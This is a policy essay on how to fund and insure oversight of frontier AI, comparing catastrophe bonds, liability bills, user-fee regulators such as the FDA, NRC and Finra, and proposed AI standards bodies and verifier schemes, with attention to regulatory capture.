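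AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the risks that insurers won't take. Investors put up money and earn a high rate of interest, but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Suppose developers sold $1 billion of these bonds and paid investors 10 percent a year above what the money earned in safe deposits. That would cost developers $100 million a year, less than the $150 million levy, and the full $1 billion would be available from the first day. If investors demanded higher rates from riskier developers, developers would also have a financial reason to be careful. But investors have no history of AI disasters from which to work out a price.

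Legislators are also considering changes to liability itself, in opposite directions. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they were not at fault. The institute objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to business customers, who can do little to test the models. Strict liability gives developers the strongest reason to be careful, but victims can't collect more than a developer owns.

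An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would instead limit when people can sue developers over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The limit would protect only developers that did not act intentionally or recklessly and that publish safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Neither condition requires developers to set aside money for victims. Nuclear operators also have limited liability, but they must carry $500 million of insurance at each site and cover one another's accidents for up to $15 billion more.

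## Paying for oversight and research without control by the payers

A compensation fund can pay most claims by following a table or formula, but inspectors and research funders have to use their judgement, and the companies that pay them have a stake in what they decide. Economists call it capture when a regulator or fund serves those who pay for it.

### How money turns into influence

A regulator is easier to pressure when few companies fund it. If 3,000 companies share its budget, it can offend any one of them without risking much of its funding, but if three AI developers equally share a budget of $150 million, each can threaten to withdraw $50 million.

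Payers also gain influence when the regulator has to negotiate its fees with them, because they can ask for something in return, such as faster decisions. A regulator whose budget depends on the industry's size loses income when it restricts the industry.

A regulator's staff may be reluctant to upset an industry they expect to work for later. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced cancer drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration and found in 2016 that 15 of the 26 who had left went on to work or consult for drug companies. That doesn't show they had gone easy on those companies, since few other employers need people who understand drug trials. AI has the same problem. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the people who can test the most advanced models increasingly work for the companies that build them.

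### Drug reviews with a deadline

Until 1992, general taxes paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and companies complained that the reviews were slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began paying for reviewers. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, and about $440,000 a year for each prescription product on the market. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs.

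Congress renews the law every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated what the money will pay for. The agency's main commitment is to work quickly, and it aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months, and on urgent ones within six.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before one of these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the difference was not statistically significant in the agency's own records. The researchers corrected their data and still found more safety problems among the drugs approved just before a deadline.

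Other economists think the fees have saved lives overall. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years.

Both findings could be right, since a deadline can speed up the approval of good drugs and also rush a few bad ones through. The fee alone probably didn't cause the rushed approvals, because a tax-funded agency could face the same deadline. But the industry got the deadline in exchange for the money, and an AI regulator would have to watch for that kind of deal.

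*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses OpenAI's plan for compulsory government tests before a model's release. The plan sets a deadline, and if the testers miss it, the developer can release the model anyway. By contrast, a drug isn't approved when the FDA misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, anyone who could keep the testing centre short of money could also stop it from finishing in time, so that models are released before testing is complete.

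The drug law has one safeguard worth copying. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a floor that rises with inflation. Without that rule, Congress could cut the agency's tax funding by a dollar for each dollar of fees, and the industry's share would grow while the budget stayed the same.

### Reactor inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Operators pay a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on their reviews and inspections, and annual fees of roughly $5 million per reactor cover most of the rest. Congress sets the commission's budget, so operators don't negotiate with the commission over how much to pay.

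This arrangement works poorly when the industry shrinks. If 10 of the 95 reactors closed and the total bill stayed the same, the fee for each of the other 85 would rise by about 12 percent. After a run of closures, operators complained, and in 2019 Congress limited the annual fee to its 2015 level plus inflation. The commission now has fewer than 3,000 staff, down from about 4,000 in 2010.

Even a regulator that doesn't bargain over fees can put an operator's finances first. In autumn 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried about cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. Workers later found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the cooling water. The commission's inspector general concluded that staff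 had agreed to the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. Nobody showed that the commission's fees had influenced them, and a regulator funded by taxes might have made the same mistake.

### Stockbrokers who pay their own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay a share of their gross income, a charge for each registered employee, and a fee on sales of shares. In 2025 that fee was $0.000166 a share, so a firm that sold 1,000 shares for a client owed about 17 cents.

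Finra's board sets the fees and files each change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, which can suspend the change. Board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the outside members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

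Finra's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its own board found that Finra had failed to stop the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud despite warnings about him from at least five sources. But staff at the SEC, a government agency, also failed to stop the fraud for more than a decade after they began to suspect Stanford in 1997.

A private regulator also needs government backing. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked Finra from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional.

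### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Commission charges an annual fee to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to cover the cost of supervising them. It divides its estimated costs among the services according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit.

The first round of fees, in 2023, came to about €45 million. Meta's share was about €11 million, close to its limit of $11.6 million (0.05 percent of its 2022 profit of $23.2 billion). Loss-making platforms paid nothing, and the other companies covered their share. Meta objected that a loss-making platform could be just as expensive to supervise. The same formula would charge an unprofitable AI developer nothing, however many people used its models.

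Meta and TikTok went to court over how the Commission had counted their users, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees. The court didn't object to the fee itself or to the amounts. It held that the method of counting users was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that the Parliament and member states can block, instead of in the individual fee decisions. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgment became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, and the companies therefore got no immediate refund.

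The fee's total is small and its base is simple, but it still led to two lawsuits. A law that charged AI companies by the token or by compute would need to define how to count tokens or compute, either in the law or in a formal rule.

### Four plans for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on Finra. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that it would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry if needed. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create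 an AI standards body*, 2026).

The Trump administration was considering a similar regulator under the SEC, but Claims Journal reported that it was unclear how the government would fund it. The plan then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

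The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies plan to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Its funding rules aren't public either, but if the founders split its funding equally, losing one would cut its income by a third.

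This version copies Finra's funding but lacks the thousands of members and the SEC supervision that restrain Finra. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The charge has some basis, because 李 reports that the authority would decide which models need evaluation, and its founders would compete with the makers of those models.

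The FRONTIER Act would use private inspectors instead. Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

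The developer would choose and pay the verifier. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this kind of arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. A verifier with only a few clients could face severe pressure to please them. If it had two, it could lose half its income when one left.

The bill has several defences against this. The department must find that a verifier is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must revoke the licence if models it verified prove unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The department could also demand an extra assessment at any time, and Congress's audit office would report every year on the verifiers' independence. But verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless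 verifier would risk little more than its licence.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better way to pay verifiers. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the regulator to change this for a random half of the factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the regulator changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of this came from the central pool. Congress could still adopt the whole package by having the Commerce Department bill developers and assign the verifiers itself.

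The FRONTIER Act includes a fee, but only to pay for a register of developers. The department would set the fee to cover the register's costs, and a developer that paid late would owe $10,000 a day. The bill has no money for the officials who license and check the verifiers, so Congress would have to fund them separately, and it hasn't acted quickly on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

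ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to turn the government's AI testing centre into an independent regulator that licenses training runs, large data centres and applications. The President would nominate its commissioners, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for it, as they do at the FDA.

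| Plan | Who sets the payment | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided; the board, if it copies Finra | The board, subject to the government |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably the founding companies | Any founder, by leaving |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developer and verifier, by contract | The developer, by hiring another verifier |
| ControlAI's public agency | Congress, after talks with the industry if it copies the FDA | Congress, with the industry lobbying it |

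Khan argues that with only about five leading laboratories, government-run assessment could be more independent than a new market of private assessors and quicker to set up. That seems right for the judgements that matter most. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only funders outside the industry pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This division is sensible because a company gains much more from influencing the definition of a safe model than from influencing the purchase of computers.

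### Earmarked money that went astray

Earmarking, or reserving the money from a charge for a stated purpose, can fail even when the charge works as intended, as happened with American nuclear power.

From 1983, nuclear power companies paid the US government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they generated and sold. In return, the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by 31 January 1998. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year contributed $10. The electricity was easy to meter, and the fee raised about $750 million a year for the Nuclear Waste Fund.

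The government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the repository, but Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the Energy Department to stop charging for a repository it was no longer planning, and the fee fell to zero in May 2014. The fund has since grown to more than $40 billion, mostly through interest. Power companies sued over the broken promise and have collected more than $10 billion from taxpayers, not from the fund.

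Politics over the site caused most of the damage, but the budget rules made it worse. The fees came in automatically and made the federal deficit look smaller, while Congress had to approve spending from the fund each year, in competition with other programmes. Legislators therefore had more reason to keep collecting the fees than to spend them.

Money raised for one purpose can also be spent on others. In 1998 the big American tobacco companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. Many people expected much of it to go towards helping smokers quit, but the agreement didn't require that. States now spend around 3 percent of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people stop.

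Weinberg would hold the money from his token tax in a "lockbox" outside the ordinary budget until the needs of displaced workers are clearer, and the law would prevent other uses. This would probably stop the kind of diversion that happened with tobacco money. It would not have helped the Nuclear Waste Fund, whose money was already reserved by law, but nobody could agree to spend it.

Weinberg's plan avoids one weakness of the waste fund because it doesn't depend on a single project in a single place. It suits victims' compensation best, since a fund for rare disasters has to build up money before anyone knows who will need it. It is a poor fit for safety research. If an office needed $155 million a year and Congress argued for five years about how to spend it, $775 million would pile up while the research went undone.

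A lockbox for safety would need a default rule for spending the money if Congress doesn't act. The law could, for example, let the office spend a set amount each year without a further vote, and send any money unspent after three years to a named research programme. Congress could still change the law, as it can with any lockbox.

### A tax or a fee

In American law, whether a charge is a tax or a fee affects who can set the amount and how the charge gets through Congress. A tax raises money for the general public, while a fee pays for a service or for the cost of regulating the payer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that, under the general law on agency fees, an agency could charge companies only for the value of what they received, not the full cost of regulating them. To recover more, an agency needs specific authorisation from Congress, which Congress gave for nuclear regulation.

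A tax has an advantage in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. But senators can strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. A levy on chips or tokens would probably survive this test, while a duty to test models or report incidents probably wouldn't. Congress might therefore find it easier to raise money for an AI inspectorate than to pass rules for it to enforce.

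In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court considered how much of this work Congress can hand over. The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which spends roughly $8 billion a year on phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls. A private company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage every three months.

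The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, rejected a lower court's finding that Congress had given away its power to tax. Congress had told the commission to raise an amount "sufficient" for defined purposes, which the majority read as setting both a maximum and a minimum. The Court accepted the private company's role because the company only advised and the commission made the decisions.

An AI law could use the same structure. Congress could tell an agency to collect enough money to test a defined class of models, without fixing the rate in advance. A private standards body could estimate the cost, but a government agency would have to approve the charge. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could collect dues from companies that chose to join, but it couldn't tax those that didn't.

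The Universal Service Fund's percentage charge rose from under 6 percent in 2000 to about 36 percent in 2025 as people moved from phone calls to internet services that owed nothing. A fee on tokens that companies sell could rise in the same way if users moved to models on their own machines.

### Who should choose the research

Companies already pay for some outside safety research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million in pledges. The companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has run it directly since 2025. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants in December 2023 through a programme tied to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. About 2,700 people applied and 50 received money. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024.

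These sums are tiny beside the industry's spending, and a company can stop paying whenever its priorities change. Sponsors can also affect results. A 2017 Cochrane review that pooled studies of drugs and medical devices found that those paid for by the manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely to report favourable results than those with other funding. This can happen without dishonesty, for instance when sponsors fund only studies they expect to have favourable results.

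Car makers have paid for research under stricter rules since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. The US government and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding, but independent scientists choose the projects and review the results, and neither funder can block publication. In the 1990s industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and the institute commissioned a new analysis of the data. That analysis confirmed the link in 2000, against the car makers' interests.

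The British government's AI Security Institute started a similar program, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI later added several million pounds. The institute, not the companies, runs the selection of projects. But the companies still decide whether to give again, a choice that a compulsory levy would remove.

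The experts will have connections to the industry, whoever chooses them. 李 reports that Paul Christiano, whom the three companies have considered as a scientific adviser to their new authority, advises the government's testing centre and also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the best-qualified people. It would be more practical to publish members' interests, keep them out of decisions about their own employers, and give each a single fixed term, so that nobody needs the companies' approval for reappointment.

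### Steady money and independent money

A flat charge gives steadier income than a per-use fee. The FDA found that its income from application fees varied because companies submit more drugs in some years than in others. Since October 2017 it has aimed to collect 80 percent of its drug fees from the annual charge on marketed products and only 20 percent from applications.

A per-use fee also gives the regulator a reason to want more use. Suppose an office is funded by a fee of 0.155 percent on $100 billion in annual AI sales, or $155 million a year. If it suspended a model that accounted for a fifth of those sales for six months, and the customers didn't switch to another model, it would lose $15.5 million, whereas it would lose nothing if developers split a fixed bill. If sales fell by 30 percent in a slump, the office funded by per-use fees would have to cut $46.5 million from its budget,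 perhaps just when struggling developers were cutting their own safety teams.

The flat charge has a different weakness, because its payers are few and know exactly what they pay. Five developers sharing $155 million equally would owe $31 million each, and if one left, the others would each owe almost $39 million. They would then have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller budget, as reactor operators did. Charging per chip or token instead wouldn't help much, since a few companies would still pay most of the bill.

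A regulator's independence depends more on who decides the total it receives than on whether the money comes from a flat levy or a per-use fee. The safest arrangement is for the legislature to fix the total for several years, with a rise for inflation, and for the tax office to collect it. The regulator would then have no fees to negotiate, and a company that disliked its findings would have to persuade a majority of legislators instead of threatening to leave.

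That protection has limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator of lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the maximum it could take by almost half, in a budget bill that passed the Senate by a single vote.
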